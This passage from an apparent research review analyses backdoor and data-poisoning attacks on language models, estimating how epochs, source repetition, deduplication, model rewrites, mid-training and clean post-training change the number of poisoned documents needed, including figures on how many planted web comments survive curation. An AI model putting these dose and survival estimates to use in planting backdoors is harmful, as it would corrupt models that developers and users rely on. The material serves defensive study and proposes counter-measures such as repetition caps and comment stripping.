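*Which Factors Make Code LLMs More Vulnerable to Backdoor Attacks?* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2025) varied the number of epochs while keeping the poisoned examples the same. The study, which also circulates as *Backdoors in Code Summarizers*, was discussed earlier for its results on batch size. The researchers fine-tuned small models that describe code, usually on 10,000 examples, and trained them to give one fixed description whenever the code contained a trigger.

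With five poisoned examples, ASR was higher in epochs four to ten than in the first three. Counting repeats, the model had seen 5 to 15 poisoned examples in total during the first three epochs and 20 to 50 during the later ones, so repetition helped. Training for too many epochs could lower ASR again, possibly through overfitting. With 500 poisoned examples, ASR sometimes peaked in the first epoch, so repeating them did not raise it further.

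These results show that repeating a few poisoned examples can strengthen a backdoor, but they don't show how a repeat compares with a new example. That would require comparing a model trained on five poisoned examples for ten epochs with one trained on 50 for one epoch. Even then, the first model would have had ten times as much clean training. All the poisoned examples in this study have the same response, and in some versions the same trigger, so they differ only in the surrounding code. Repeats are therefore probably closer in value to new examples here than they would be for a backdoor with more varied documents.

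The number of epochs also affects how to interpret another result from the study, in which 20 poisoned examples among 454,451 were enough to implant a backdoor. Training on those 20 examples for ten epochs would give 200 exposures, close to the number in the 72-model experiment. This makes it hard to compare the dose required in a fine-tuning study with the dose required in a single pass unless the researchers report both the number of distinct poisoned examples and the number of epochs.

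Results from *Homeopathic Learning* support repetition less, because the model needed to contrast poisoned examples with clean ones, and more passes over the poisoned examples alone could not provide that contrast. Some runs learned the behaviour and lost it in later epochs. They might have overfitted, like the models that Lee and colleagues saw collapse. The comparison is loose, though, because the training data in *Homeopathic Learning* never showed the behaviour openly.

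### An experiment that would compare repeats with new documents

The design from *Octen-WebGR* would work for backdoors with few changes. Researchers could choose 250 positions in a pretraining run and fill them with either different poisoned documents or repeats of a smaller set. Only the number of distinct documents would vary between versions, while the clean text, the learning rate and the amount of later training in which the model could forget the backdoor would stay the same. The table shows the expected outcomes for the gibberish backdoor, given that 250 documents were enough in a single pass and 100 were not.

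| Distinct documents | Exposures of each | Total exposures | If only exposures count | If only distinct documents count |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 250 | 1 | 250 | works | works |
| 50 | 5 | 250 | works | fails |
| 25 | 10 | 250 | works | fails |
| 50 | 1 | 50 | fails | fails |

The researchers would need to test each model with the trigger in two kinds of context, the openings of the poisoned documents and text the model has never seen. A model that responds only in the first has memorised the documents without learning a general rule. The researchers should also score the gibberish with a separate model. The poisoned model would assign high probability to a string it had memorised, so using it to measure perplexity could miss a backdoor that is obvious to a reader.

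If the results fall between the two extremes, a second round could measure the required dose D for each number of repeats r and calculate

γ = log(D for one exposure / D for r exposures) / log(r)

A γ of 1 means a repeat counts as much as a new document, and a γ of 0 means it adds nothing. If a backdoor needed 200 documents with one exposure each but 76 with five, γ would be 0.6.

Each dose would need to be tested with more than three random seeds. The same test on the language-switching backdoor, in which the model has to produce sensible German, would show whether repeating the gibberish documents is less useful because their content is random.

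## Data sources that are sampled more than once

Repeating a source gives an attacker more exposures, but many planted documents never reach the model, because developers curate web text before training, which means removing pages that look like spam, duplicates or poor writing. The number of exposures an attacker gets is

exposures = documents planted × share that survives curation × times the model sees each survivor

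Suppose someone plants 100 documents, 30% survive, and the developer samples the source four times. The model then sees 30 distinct documents four times each, for 120 exposures. In the 72-model experiment, 100 documents seen once were too few and 250 were enough. The 120 exposures fall between those numbers, but the 30 documents are well below both. The attack is probably stronger than 30 documents seen once but weaker than 120, because a repeat seems to teach the model less than a new document.

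### How a weight becomes a number of passes

A training mix gives each source a weight, usually its share of the training tokens. *Introspective X Training* (2026), a study of training on text labelled for quality, converts a weight into passes through the source:

passes = weight × total training tokens / tokens in the source

One of its mixes holds 106.2 billion tokens, including 7.8 billion tokens of reasoning examples. At a weight of 7.33%, the model trains on these examples once. At 10.5%, it makes 0.105 × 106.2 / 7.8 = 1.43 passes over them.

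Developers have repeated favoured sources in training data for years. *What's In My Big Data?* (2023), an audit of large training collections, found that 139 million documents in the Pile, an early public collection, fell into 64.6 million groups of identical texts. It attributes this to deliberate oversampling of some sources. *Dolma* (2024), which presents an open collection of three trillion tokens, says it is common practice to give knowledge-rich documents extra weight. One of its test mixes doubled the weight of academic papers, Wikipedia, Wikibooks and older books.

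The best-documented recent recipe is in *Olmo 3* (2025), the Allen Institute for AI's report on its newer open models. The last column of the table is the number of tokens in the final mix divided by the number available. The 7-billion-parameter model trained on this mix once.

| Source | Tokens available | Tokens in the mix | Weight | Average passes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Web pages (Common Crawl) | 8.14 trillion | 4.51 trillion | 76.1% | 0.55 |
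| Academic PDFs | 972 billion | 805 billion | 13.6% | 0.83 |
| Code from GitHub | 137 billion | 409 billion | 6.89% | 3.0 |
| Mathematical web pages | 34.1 billion | 152 billion | 2.56% | 4.5 |
| arXiv papers | 21.4 billion | 50.8 billion | 0.86% | 2.4 |
| Wikipedia and Wikibooks | 3.69 billion | 2.51 billion | 0.04% | 0.68 |

Wikipedia, the usual example of a source that developers repeat, appears less than once on average. The model sees code and mathematical web pages most often. A developer who assumed that the best-known source had the most influence would look for poison in the wrong place. (Late-phase mixes have their own weights, and *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025) describes repeating some sources up to four times in one.)

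The average of 0.55 for web pages is misleading because the developers sampled different pages at very different rates. They sorted the pages into 24 topics and 20 quality levels, and gave each of the 480 groups its own rate, up to seven. In one illustration in the report, they discard the lowest 40% of pages and use the top 5% seven times.

Suppose 100 poisoned pages are spread evenly over the quality levels in that illustration, and the model sees each page in the middle 55% once. Then 40 pages are discarded, 55 give one exposure each and five give seven each. That makes 90 exposures from 60 documents, with five pages supplying 39% of them. The last factor in the exposure formula must be an average over surviving documents only, because using 0.55 there would count the discarded pages twice.

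### Small test runs miss the repetition

Developers often choose source weights by training small models on many candidate mixes. Olmo 3 used 30-million-parameter models trained on 3 billion tokens each. In such a run, a weight of 6.89% for code is about 207 million tokens, or 0.15% of the code available. A given poisoned file has roughly a 1 in 660 chance of appearing, whereas the full run includes it three times. A backdoor that depends on repetition would not show up in the small runs.

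*Repetition Mismatch* (2026) addresses the same problem when choosing data source weights, controlling repetition in small experiments by subsampling each source. This isn't enough for measuring backdoors, because subsampling also removes most of the poisoned documents, and a backdoor seems to depend on how many there are. A small test would have to shrink the clean text, keep all the poisoned documents and repeat them as often as the full run would.

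### Removing duplicates, then adding repeats

Posting the same text in many places gains an attacker little, because developers remove duplicates. The Olmo 3 team cut 38.7 billion web documents to 12.8 billion by removing exact copies, then to 9.8 billion by removing near-identical pages. A last step deleted long passages that recurred across documents. The team then repeated only pages that scored well on quality.

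Other developers use the number of copies as the quality score. *K2-V2* (2025), the report on an open 70-billion-parameter model, describes keeping one document from each group of near-duplicates and weighting it by the group's size. A web document with 2 to 5 copies gets a weight of 3, one with up to 100 gets 5, one with up to 1,000 gets 8, and one with more than 1,000 gets 10. Web documents that had at least one near-duplicate, and the question-and-answer versions made from them, make up about 49% of the training mix.

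Under these rules, 50 near-identical copies of a poisoned text become one distinct document that the model trains on five times as often as a text without copies. With 5,000 copies, it trains on the document ten times as often. Copying therefore increases how often the model trains on the poisoned text, but far less than in proportion to the number of copies.

*Datasets, Documents, and Repetitions* (2025) provides some of the evidence that duplicates signal quality. It reports that, when training on only part of a web collection, a random sample gave better models than a sample from a deduplicated version, in which popular pages were no longer more likely to be picked. *FineWeb2* (2025), which describes a multilingual web collection, calls adding the repeats back "rehydration". Instead of choosing by hand how heavily to repeat documents, it bases the weight for each size of duplicate group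 on the share of documents that pass the quality filters.

The *xGen-small Technical Report* (2025) recommends keeping several variants from each group, so that extra sampling draws on different wordings. Repeats of a poisoned text would then behave a little more like new documents.

*SoftDedup* (2024) goes the other way and gives common text less weight:

weight of a text ∝ 1 / (probability of the text)

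A sampling rule can give less weight to text that has a higher probability under a simple statistical model of word sequences. This would reduce exposures to a widely copied poisoned text. But the gibberish in the 72-model experiment is extremely improbable, so the same rule would raise its weight unless a quality filter removed it first.

Source weights also don't account for text that enters a mix in more than one form. In the K2-V2 mix, the best web pages appear once unchanged and again with generated questions and answers attached, and the code collection appears in three arrangements. Olmo 3's mathematical pages and its general web pool both come from Common Crawl, so some pages may be in both. To find how often a model sees one document, a developer has to add up how often it sees each version.

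### How much planted text reaches the training data

Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026) estimated the share of planted text that survives curation in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*. They studied comments, which let outsiders add text to pages they don't own. Their method, HALFLIFE, multiplies together the chances of passing each stage between a web page and the training data. To avoid harming real sites, they replaced comments in saved Common Crawl pages with their own text, then ran the pages through the extraction tool and filters used for Olmo 3.

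| Stage | Share that passes | Pages left from 10,000 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Page has comments | 3.4% | 340 |
| Comment survives text extraction | 71.9% | 244 |
| Page passes rule-based filters | 28.8% | 70 |
| Page passes English-language filters | 40.4% | 28 |
| Page passes quality filter | 47.1% | 13 |

The overall estimate is 0.13% of pages, although the paper's introduction gives 0.15%. Wikipedia makes up 0.067% of the documents in the pool that Olmo 3's training data came from, so comments could in principle reach more documents than Wikipedia contains.

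The 0.13% includes the chance that a random page has comments at all. The exposure formula starts with text already on a page, so the relevant share is 0.719 × 0.055, or about 4%. A thousand planted comments would leave about 40 poisoned pages. HALFLIFE does not count repeated sampling of these pages. If the developer sampled each one between one and seven times, the model would get 40 to 280 exposures, though the upper figure requires every page to be in the top quality level.

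From their estimate and the figure of 250 documents, Graf and colleagues conclude that an attacker would have to try 100,000 to 1 million pages. That range is probably too low for a backdoor like the one in the 72-model experiment. The planted comments averaged 37.5 words, or perhaps 50 tokens, inside pages of ordinary text, whereas the poisoned documents in that experiment averaged 1,680 tokens. The 3.4% also includes all pages with comments, though only about 23% of such pages in the paper's platform survey allowed posting without an account.

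The estimate also depends on one public set of filters, and companies' private filters may be stricter or looser. The researchers revised the planted text over several rounds using feedback from the filters, but this did not significantly improve its survival.

By contrast, Graf and colleagues found no text advertisements in over a million advertising slots on 330,567 saved pages, because the advertisements load only when a browser runs the page's code. If no planted advertisements are saved, planting more of them or sampling the pages more often makes no difference.

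### Forty texts repeated thousands of times

An experiment in the same paper shows how exposures add up when the distinct texts stay fixed. Graf and colleagues pretrained models of 65 million to 1.3 billion parameters with planted texts that favoured one company over a rival, then measured how often each model preferred the favoured company in 20 new comparisons. The planted texts had no trigger, so this was not a backdoor.

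Each run used 40 distinct texts, which the researchers repeated until they filled 0.001%, 0.01% or 0.1% of the training tokens. Larger models trained on more tokens, so the same percentage meant more repeats. The table assumes 50 tokens per text and sorts six of the runs by the amount of poison. The last column compares each model with a clean one of the same size.

| Poisoned tokens | Repeats of each text | Parameters | Poisoning rate | Rise in preference |
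| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 26,000 | about 13 | 65 million | 0.001% | 3.0 points |
| 104,000 | about 50 | 260 million | 0.001% | 6.5 points |
| 260,000 | about 130 | 65 million | 0.01% | 9.5 points |
| 284,000 | about 140 | 709 million | 0.001% | 11.1 points |
| 2.6 million | about 1,300 | 65 million | 0.1% | 18.6 points |
| 2.8 million | about 1,400 | 709 million | 0.01% | 17.6 points |

The third and fourth runs had nearly the same amount of poison and a similar effect, although their poisoning rates differ tenfold. The same is true of the last two. The match is looser elsewhere: a 150-million-parameter model with 600,000 poisoned tokens shifted by 16 points, and a 1.3-billion-parameter model with 520,000 shifted by 11.2. Still, the number of exposures predicts the effect much better than the poisoning rate does, as in the 72-model experiment, and here all the extra exposures came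 from repetition.

The gain per repeat falls steeply. In the smallest model, going from 13 to 130 repeats added 6.5 points, and going from 130 to 1,300 added 9.1. No run in the study shifted by much more than 20 points. The experiment can't show how many new texts would have had the same effect as the repeats, because the researchers never varied the number of distinct texts.

### Text that a model has rewritten

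Some developers have a language model rewrite web pages in cleaner prose, and train on the result. Each rewrite can carry the poison into the training data again, so for one surviving document

exposures = passes over the original + rewrites × share of rewrites that keep the poison

Graf and colleagues measured that share by having GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model, paraphrase 257 to 310 poisoned pages for each of four attacks. The last two columns show the formula's results for a page rewritten four times.

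| Planted behaviour | Share of rewrites that keep it | Exposures, original and four rewrites | Exposures, four rewrites only |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A false claim in ordinary prose | 65.3% | 3.6 | 2.6 |
| Harmful compliance after a trigger (trigger kept) | 6.7% | 1.3 | 0.27 |
| Gibberish after a trigger | 1.2% | 1.05 | 0.05 |
| Repeating earlier text after a trigger | 1.0% | 1.04 | 0.04 |

Rewriting documents multiplies the claims they contain. It also nearly erases these backdoors, but only if the developer drops the original documents. The test used artificial triggers and a single rewriting model, so it doesn't cover every kind of trigger.

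In the second attack, the harmful answers survived in 70% of rewrites, far more often than the trigger did. Rewrites that keep the answer but lose the trigger would teach the model to comply without any trigger. That is also a safety problem, but ordinary testing is much more likely to find it than to find a backdoor.

Developers also have models write new training text from scratch. *Virus Infection Attack on LLMs* (2025) poisoned models with ordinary attacks and examined the synthetic text the models produced. Less than 0.1% of that text contained poison, even when poison made up 40% of the model's training data. This suggests that ordinary attacks rarely spread through synthetic text, but it doesn't show the same for attacks designed to spread that way.

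Safety classifiers, the small models that check requests to a chatbot, need many examples of new attacks, so developers expand the few they have. In *Rapid Poison*, Huang, Chang and colleagues (2026) studied a system that turned 900 collected attacks, 300 from each of three methods, into 3,000 training examples, an average of 3.33 per original. At that rate, 18 poisoned originals could become 60 examples, or 1% of a training set of 6,000. They found that poison could pass through this step and change what the classifier flagged, so developers have to check the originals as well as the finished set.

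### Exact copies or paraphrases

A developer who wants more of a scarce kind of text can copy it or paraphrase it. *Boundary-targeted Membership Inference Attacks on Safety Classifiers* (Hughes, Jha and colleagues, 2026) compared the two methods by doubling and quadrupling the training examples of classifiers with 1 and 3 billion parameters. It measured how well an outsider could tell whether an example had been in the training data, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is certainty. Membership was easiest to detect for the examples that were hardest for a separate classifier to label.

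For these hard examples, exact copying raised the score by 0.11 when it doubled the data and by 0.14 when it quadrupled the data. Paraphrasing lowered the score by 0.08 and 0.10, respectively, and still made the classifiers more accurate than they were without extra examples.

This measures memorisation, not backdoors. But the accuracy gain shows that the paraphrases still taught the general rule, so paraphrasing a poisoned example could make it harder to trace while leaving a backdoor intact, provided the trigger survived. A low memorisation score therefore doesn't mean that a dataset is free of poison.

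### Counting, capping and checking

The data mix determines how many times the model sees each document, so a developer can calculate this before training starts. The count has to be made for each document, including its rewrites and its appearances in other sources, because an average over a source hides the pages that the model sees seven times.

Capping how many times each document can be sampled raises the number of distinct documents an attacker needs. If only the number of exposures mattered, 250 exposures would take 25 documents under a cap of ten, 36 under a cap of seven, 63 under a cap of four and 125 under a cap of two. These are the worst cases for the developer, because the attacker would need more documents if repeats were less effective than new documents.

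Caps on repetition have a drawback when good text is scarce, but developers already use them for other reasons. The Olmo 3 team avoided repeating any source more than about four to seven times. *Scaling Laws for Mixture Pretraining Under Data Constraints* (2026) found that when high-quality pools were small, the harm from repeating them outweighed the advantage of their quality. A lower cap may therefore improve the model as well as limit its exposure to poison.

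Checking the most repeated sources first also helps when a developer can check only part of the data. In the Olmo 3 recipe, the three sources that average more than one pass hold 2% of the available tokens but supply 10% of the training tokens. Removing one poisoned mathematical page prevents 4.5 exposures on average, compared with 0.68 for a Wikipedia article. The developer should then adjust the order for how easily outsiders can add text, because a heavily weighted source that outsiders cannot edit is less urgent than a public one. The developer should also check the top quality level of general web pages early, whatever the average number of passes for the web as a whole.

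Some measures lower the survival share instead. Graf and colleagues suggest stripping comments before text extraction or filtering them separately, giving less weight to pages where anyone can post, and comparing crawls of the same page to spot newly added comments. Stripping comments also removes some genuine discussion, but it blocks this route completely, no matter how often the mix repeats the page.

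## Mid-training and annealing

Many developers end pretraining with a short phase on a smaller, more carefully chosen data mix while the learning rate falls towards zero. They call this phase mid-training or annealing, depending on whether they are emphasizing the data or the learning rate. Poisoned documents in this phase could be unusually powerful, because little clean pretraining follows them, or unusually weak, because each update barely changes the weights. Hu and colleagues took their models straight from pretraining to fine-tuning, and they say it is unknown whether poison persists differently in such a phase.

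### Where the phase comes from

The two-stage recipe goes back to *MiniCPM* (2024), which presents two small models of 1.2 and 2.4 billion parameters. The researchers held the learning rate constant for about 1 trillion tokens of ordinary text, then began a decay stage in which

rate = peak × 0.5^(s / 5,000)

where s is the number of updates since the decay began. The rate therefore halved every 5,000 updates, or about 20 billion tokens. During this stage they mixed in instruction data, meaning tasks and questions with good answers, which developers had normally kept for fine-tuning.

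The researchers held back the good data until the learning rate began to fall because the loss drops sharply at that point, while the weights change less. At a constant rate, the weights change a lot from one checkpoint to the next, but the loss hardly improves. In a test on a 36-million-parameter model, a decay stage of 10% of the tokens was long enough for the full benefit, but one of 2.5% was not. Holding back the good data also meant that the researchers did not have to repeat a small dataset throughout a run whose length they had not fixed in advance.

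Later developers kept the idea but changed the proportions. The table compares MiniCPM with the small model in *SmolLM2* (2025), two French–English models from *Gaperon* (2025), and the OLMo 2 phase that Banaei and colleagues repeated.

| Model | Length of the final phase | Share of pretraining | Learning rate during the phase |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MiniCPM, 2.4 billion parameters | about 100 billion tokens | 9% | halves every 20 billion tokens |
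| SmolLM2 | 1 trillion | 9% | falls to zero |
| Gaperon, 24 billion parameters | 100 billion | 5% | falls to zero |
| Gaperon, 1.5 billion parameters | 100 billion | 3% | constant, at a tenth of its starting value |
| OLMo 2, 1 billion parameters | 50 billion | 1.2% | falls to zero |

*Index SLM Technical Report* (2026) describes a recipe that lowers the learning rate to 1% of its peak over 400 billion tokens. Benchmark scores kept improving throughout the decay.

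The data mixes differ even more. OLMo 2 used more strictly filtered web pages together with specialised data, much of it synthetic, according to *2 OLMo 2 Furious*. *MiniLingua* (2025), on a small model for European languages, describes a last phase with 30% high-quality data and 70% web text. The Gaperon developers raised instruction-like data from a few per cent to about 20%. *Xmodel-2 Technical Report* (2024) describes more than 400 trials, which gave the best results when instruction data made up 60 to 69% of the mix. The Index developers trained one version with no instruction data. "Poison in mid-training" can therefore refer to quite different training conditions depending on the developer.

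### Why poison might count for more

The clearest reason is that little clean pretraining follows a document seen in mid-training. Halfway through OLMo 2's mid-training, 25 billion tokens of pretraining remain, compared with over 2 trillion halfway through the main run.

Poisoned documents also sit closer together in a short phase. If 250 are spread at random over the 23,852 updates of OLMo 2's mid-training, they are about 95 updates apart on average. In the main run of 4 trillion tokens, with batches of the same size, they would be about 7,600 updates apart. Under the toy model's forgetting curve, 54% of an exposure's effect remains after the shorter gap and 11% after the longer one.

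Banaei and colleagues also found evidence that related documents reinforce each other, which could help poison in a small mix. About 90% of the tokens they inserted came from arXiv papers, which made up only 0.12% of the phase. Yet arXiv papers the model had never seen also became more likely, by 0.042 in log-probability per token, compared with 0.023 for the direct effect of training on a particular paper. Poisoned documents are related by design, but the arXiv text totaled 60.8 million tokens, about 145 times the amount of poison in the 72-model experiment, and making a genre more probable is easier than teaching a response to a trigger.

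Heavier sampling adds exposures, as the previous section described for whole sources. Exposures can also increase if the web pages in a late mix come from the same crawl as the main run, because the model then trains at least twice on any page that passes both filters.

Strict quality filters concentrate some kinds of unwanted text. The Gaperon developers hid 35 benchmark questions in a collection of about 100,000 web documents and ranked everything with four quality classifiers. The classifier that OLMo 2's developers used put every question from two of the three benchmarks in the top 5%. Keeping only that top 5% would make such questions about 20 times as common in the training data. Poisoned pages that resemble the text a classifier scores highly would become more common in the same way, because these classifiers score style and usefulness and don't check for poison.

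The last reason is that instruction data in a late phase has a similar format to the data that later turns the model into an assistant, so what the model learns from it may carry over more directly. *MiniCPM* provides some evidence that the data used in the decay stage matters a great deal. Two versions of its 2.4-billion-parameter model went through that stage, one on ordinary text and the other with high-quality and instruction data mixed in, and both then received the same fine-tuning on 4 billion tokens. The version trained on the mixture scored 52.6% on a Chinese knowledge test and 42.3% on school mathematics problems, compared with 40.0% and 27.7% for the version trained on ordinary text.

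For the 1.2-billion-parameter model, doubling the fine-tuning from 6 to 12 billion tokens raised the knowledge score only from 40.9% to 41.2%, while better data in the decay stage raised it to 49.1%. The mathematics score fell from 34.2% to 31.8%. The versions with better decay data had also seen more good data in total, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of timing. It does suggest that developers should not treat the decay stage as a minor extension of pretraining in which a little contamination would be harmless.

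### Why poison might count for less

Banaei and colleagues measured how a falling learning rate changes the effect of one exposure. Documents seen in the first 4,000 updates of mid-training became more likely by 0.084 per token at the first checkpoint afterwards. For documents seen after update 20,000, when the learning rate was close to zero, the gain was only 0.022. The early documents lost most of their gain by the end of the phase, but the late ones kept 82%, so both ended with a gain of about 0.018.

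Banaei and colleagues warn that this cancellation depends on the schedule, and that a different path for the learning rate would not produce it.

These numbers also give a rough estimate of how the gain depends on the rate. The average learning rate was about 10.7 times as high for the early group as for the late one, and the gain was 3.9 times as large, so

exponent = log(3.9) / log(10.7) ≈ 0.57

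which is close to the 0.54 that the fine-tuning of GPT-3.5-turbo implied for the required dose. The agreement is partly a coincidence, because that 0.54 already includes slower forgetting at low rates and 0.57 is meant to describe the gain alone. The true figure for the gain is probably higher. The checkpoints missed the true peaks, and the early documents must have lost more before the first reading.

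Curation also works against an attacker who can only post on the open web. Late mixes contain fewer ordinary pages and more synthetic text, and the rewriting test by Graf and colleagues showed that a model's paraphrase usually drops the trigger. A poisoned page in the candidate pool may also never be selected. *Olmo 3* describes a mix of 100 billion tokens drawn from a pool of 2.19 trillion, so the average token had less than a 5% chance of selection. The mix drew more heavily on some specialised sources, including all of a 10.7-billion-token collection of synthetic mathematics and about 30% of a large instruction collection. The developers also removed text that overlapped with their evaluation tests, but this kind of filter looks for known text and would miss a poisoned document that nobody has identified.

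Gaperon shows the limits of late exposure with an 8-billion-parameter model deliberately trained on the test questions of popular benchmarks during its last 100 billion tokens. At the higher shares of test data in the mix, the model saw the same questions several hundred times. Its scores rose, but the test data had to reach 16% of the mix before the model matched Qwen-2-7B, an ordinary competitor, and its accuracy never became perfect. The paper suggests that the rest of the mix kept the model from overfitting. Above 75%, the model memorised the wording so closely that small changes in phrasing ruined its scores.

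A share of 16% is 16 billion tokens, which no realistic attacker could supply. Remembering the answers to thousands of unrelated questions is also much harder than learning one link between a trigger and a behaviour, so we can infer little from this result about how many poisoned documents a backdoor needs. It is still evidence against the idea that a model absorbs anything it sees late in training.

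### A constant rate with merged checkpoints

The argument about small updates assumes that the learning rate falls. *WSM* (2025) tests an alternative on a model with 16.3 billion parameters, of which 1.4 billion are active for any one token. After introducing the high-quality data, the researchers kept the learning rate unchanged for 400 billion tokens, then merged several checkpoints into one model.

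If a developer averages checkpoints instead of decaying the learning rate, late poison gets full-sized updates, but the averaging weakens their effect. Suppose the developer averages four evenly spaced checkpoints with equal weight. A weight change made before the first checkpoint is present in all four and keeps its full strength. A change made between the third and fourth is present only in the last, so the merged model keeps a quarter of it. Averaging can replace the decay because it shrinks recent updates in much the same way. However, the clean updates between checkpoints are also full-sized, so they erase more of the earlier poison's effect than they would under decay.

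### The last 5% of a run in the toy model

We can use the toy model from earlier sections to compare these opposing effects, again for a run of 10,000 updates. If the poisoned documents are spread evenly over the last 500 updates, each retains 0.48 units on average, compared with 0.18 if they are spread over the whole run. Suppose the gain from an exposure scales with the learning rate to the power 0.54.

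| Where the poisoned documents are | Units left per distinct document | Distinct documents needed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Spread over the whole run, constant rate | 0.18 | 112 |
| Last 5%, constant rate | 0.48 | 42 |
| Last 5%, rate falls in a straight line from the peak to zero | 0.29 | 70 |
| Last 5%, rate stays at a tenth of the peak | 0.14 | 145 |
| Last 5%, a tenth of the peak, each document seen four times | 0.55 | 36 |
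| The same, if repeats add less than new documents (power 0.6) | 0.32 | 63 |

These figures are illustrative and don't come from a backdoor experiment. They show that a late training phase can make poison more or less effective, depending on the recipe. A phase that starts at the peak learning rate makes it more effective, as in the third row. Running at a tenth of the peak throughout makes it less effective, unless the developer also repeats the source. In the fourth row, 1.3 passes over the source would cancel the disadvantage.

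The result is sensitive to the assumptions. If the gain were proportional to the learning rate, a document seen at a tenth of the peak rate would leave only 0.05 units, and matching scattered poison would take almost four passes. If forgetting depended on the summed learning rate instead of the number of updates, the 0.14 would rise to 0.20, slightly above the value for scattered poison. Real phases are also much longer than 500 updates, so the model has more time to forget the early documents. In a longer main run, scattered poison would fade more unless each exposure left a permanent trace, so poison in a late phase would look more dangerous by comparison.

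### The nearest thing to a direct test

No published experiment seems to have poisoned only the mid-training data and measured how many poisoned documents a backdoor needs. The closest evidence comes from the Gaperon models, whose developers planted two harmless backdoors during pretraining, which switch the output from English to French and to German. The models trained once on each of 25,600 poisoned samples per language, spread through runs of 2 to 4 trillion tokens that ended in a phase with about 20% instruction-like data.

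The backdoors worked on 90 to 91% of 1,000 new web documents in the 1.5-billion-parameter model, 98 to 99% in the 8-billion model and 99% in the 24-billion model. So language-switching backdoors can form in runs far longer than those of the 72-model experiment, although these runs used about a hundred times as many poisoned samples as the 250 that were enough in that experiment.

*Gaperon*'s results cannot show what the last phase contributed. If the samples were evenly spread, the final 100 billion tokens alone contained between 640 and 1,280 of them per language, depending on the model. Those might have been enough without any earlier poison, or they might have added nothing. *Gaperon* also gives only one success rate per model size, although each size has several variants, so it is unclear whether the tested models had been through the final phase. The developers promised to release intermediate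 checkpoints. A first measurement, without new training, would be to test the triggers on checkpoints from just before and just after the last 100 billion tokens.

Researchers could measure how many poisoned documents a backdoor needs by borrowing the design of *KletterMix* (2026), a study of German training data. It starts five independent runs from the same public Olmo 3 checkpoint, saved at the end of the main pretraining stage, and varies only the proportion of German data. Each run trains on 12 billion tokens in 5,723 updates, with a learning rate that warms up briefly and then falls linearly to zero. A single machine with eight GPUs was enough for the experiment.

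A backdoor experiment would vary the number of poisoned documents instead of the proportion of German data, using, say, 0, 50, 100, 250 and 500 documents and a harmless behaviour such as language switching. Repeating these runs with a constant learning rate would separate the effect of the rate from the effect of position in training. A third set of runs on ordinary web text, with the same falling rate as the first, would show whether the curated mix matters. *KletterMix* reset the optimiser's state at the start of every run, whereas Banaei and colleagues continued from the saved state. A poisoning test should follow the developer's practice, because momentum and the running measure of gradient size both affect the first updates.

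### Searching the late data

Developers and outside auditors can look for poisoned documents only in data they can search, and the mix used for annealing is easy to overlook. Nik Khah (2026), in *Detectable Only Where It Is Confounded*, used infini-gram, a public index that returns exact phrase counts, to measure how often sentences from famous books occur in the training data of OLMo 2 and Pythia. The index covers OLMo 2's main pretraining data but not its annealing mix, so the counts miss any occurrences there.

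An auditor who searched this index for a suspicious phrase and found nothing could not rule out that the model had trained on the phrase, possibly in the part of the run where a few documents might matter most. A search can also miss text that is in the index because a quotation mark is curly or a line break is in a different place, or because the index is offline. Nik Khah therefore began every batch of searches with a sentence known to be in the data.

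The data is available, but an index of it is missing. Banaei and colleagues searched all 13 components of OLMo 2's released pretraining and mid-training data, 8.3 tebibytes in total, for overlaps of at least 40 words with the documents they planned to insert, and removed 156 candidates. An index of the late mix would be small, since the mix's 50 billion tokens are about an eightieth of the main run. A check for poison would need to match passages much shorter than 40 words, because poisoned documents may share little more than the trigger.

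When the training data is closed, an outsider can only examine the model, and a single exposure to a document leaves too little evidence to identify it. Banaei and colleagues could identify only 3.8% of the inserted documents at a false-alarm rate of 1%, even by comparing their model with the released one. Testing 13 documents together detected the insertion about 80% of the time, but this required comparing each document with a similar one that the model had not trained on.

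## Clean post-training: fine-tuning, preference training and reinforcement learning

Clean post-training can remove a backdoor almost completely, leave it unchanged or reveal it for the first time, depending largely on what the model learns from the clean examples. Souly and colleagues cut a backdoor's attack success rate (ASR) below 30% with about 100 examples that contradicted the implanted behaviour. In the largest agents that Hu and colleagues trained, one backdoor's average ASR rose from 30.2% at the end of pretraining to 92.0% after clean fine-tuning.

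### How post-training differs from more pretraining

Further pretraining uses more of the same kind of text, which does little to train directly against a backdoor. Post-training uses different data. Examples of refusing harmful requests contradict a backdoor that makes the model comply with them. Other examples mainly teach a format, such as how to lay out a conversation or call a tool. These do not train against the implanted behaviour and may even teach the model a skill it needs to show that behaviour.

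*Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training* approximates the effect of one clean update as

new backdoor loss ≈ old backdoor loss − learning rate × (B · C)

B is the gradient of the backdoor loss, C is the gradient of the loss on the clean data, and B · C is their dot product. It is negative if the clean update undoes some of the backdoor, close to zero if the two gradients are unrelated, and positive if the clean data strengthens the backdoor. Corrective examples should make it clearly negative, and examples that teach only a format should leave it near zero.

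The study fine-tuned a backdoor into coding agents with 3, 7 and 30 billion parameters, then measured a scaled version of this product. It was negative at all three sizes, even though the clean software tasks did not contain the trigger. But the formula describes only one small step, and the gradients change over thousands of updates.

The stages of post-training also differ greatly in length. Hu and colleagues fine-tuned on about 144,000 examples for five epochs, or roughly 11,200 updates. Their preference training took only about 220 updates, at a peak learning rate one fortieth as high. The learning rate summed over all updates was about 2,000 times as large in fine-tuning as in preference training. Reinforcement learning used 200 tasks ten times each, or about 60 batches. A backdoor that passes unchanged through such a short preference stage might still fade in a longer one.

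### Examples that contradict the backdoor

Souly and colleagues tested corrective training on backdoors that make a model answer in German. German answers stood in for harmful behaviour, so the substitute for safety training was a set of 2,000 German questions with English answers. These examples discouraged German answers in general and could be written without knowing the trigger.

The first test of this corrective data used two GPT-3.5-turbo models, one trained on 90 poisoned examples among 10,000 and the other on 180. Between 50 and 100 corrective examples sharply weakened both backdoors, but even 1,000 did not bring the attack success rate to zero. Most of the reduction therefore took no more than about as many corrective examples as poisoned ones.

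The poisoned Pythia models had never learned to follow instructions, so the researchers first gave some of them 813 updates of general instruction training. They then trained the models on the 2,000 corrective examples for 250 updates. ASR fell almost to zero with or without the instruction stage. Corrective training looks like a much more efficient defence than clean pretraining, which left a partly working backdoor in a Pythia model after 995 updates.

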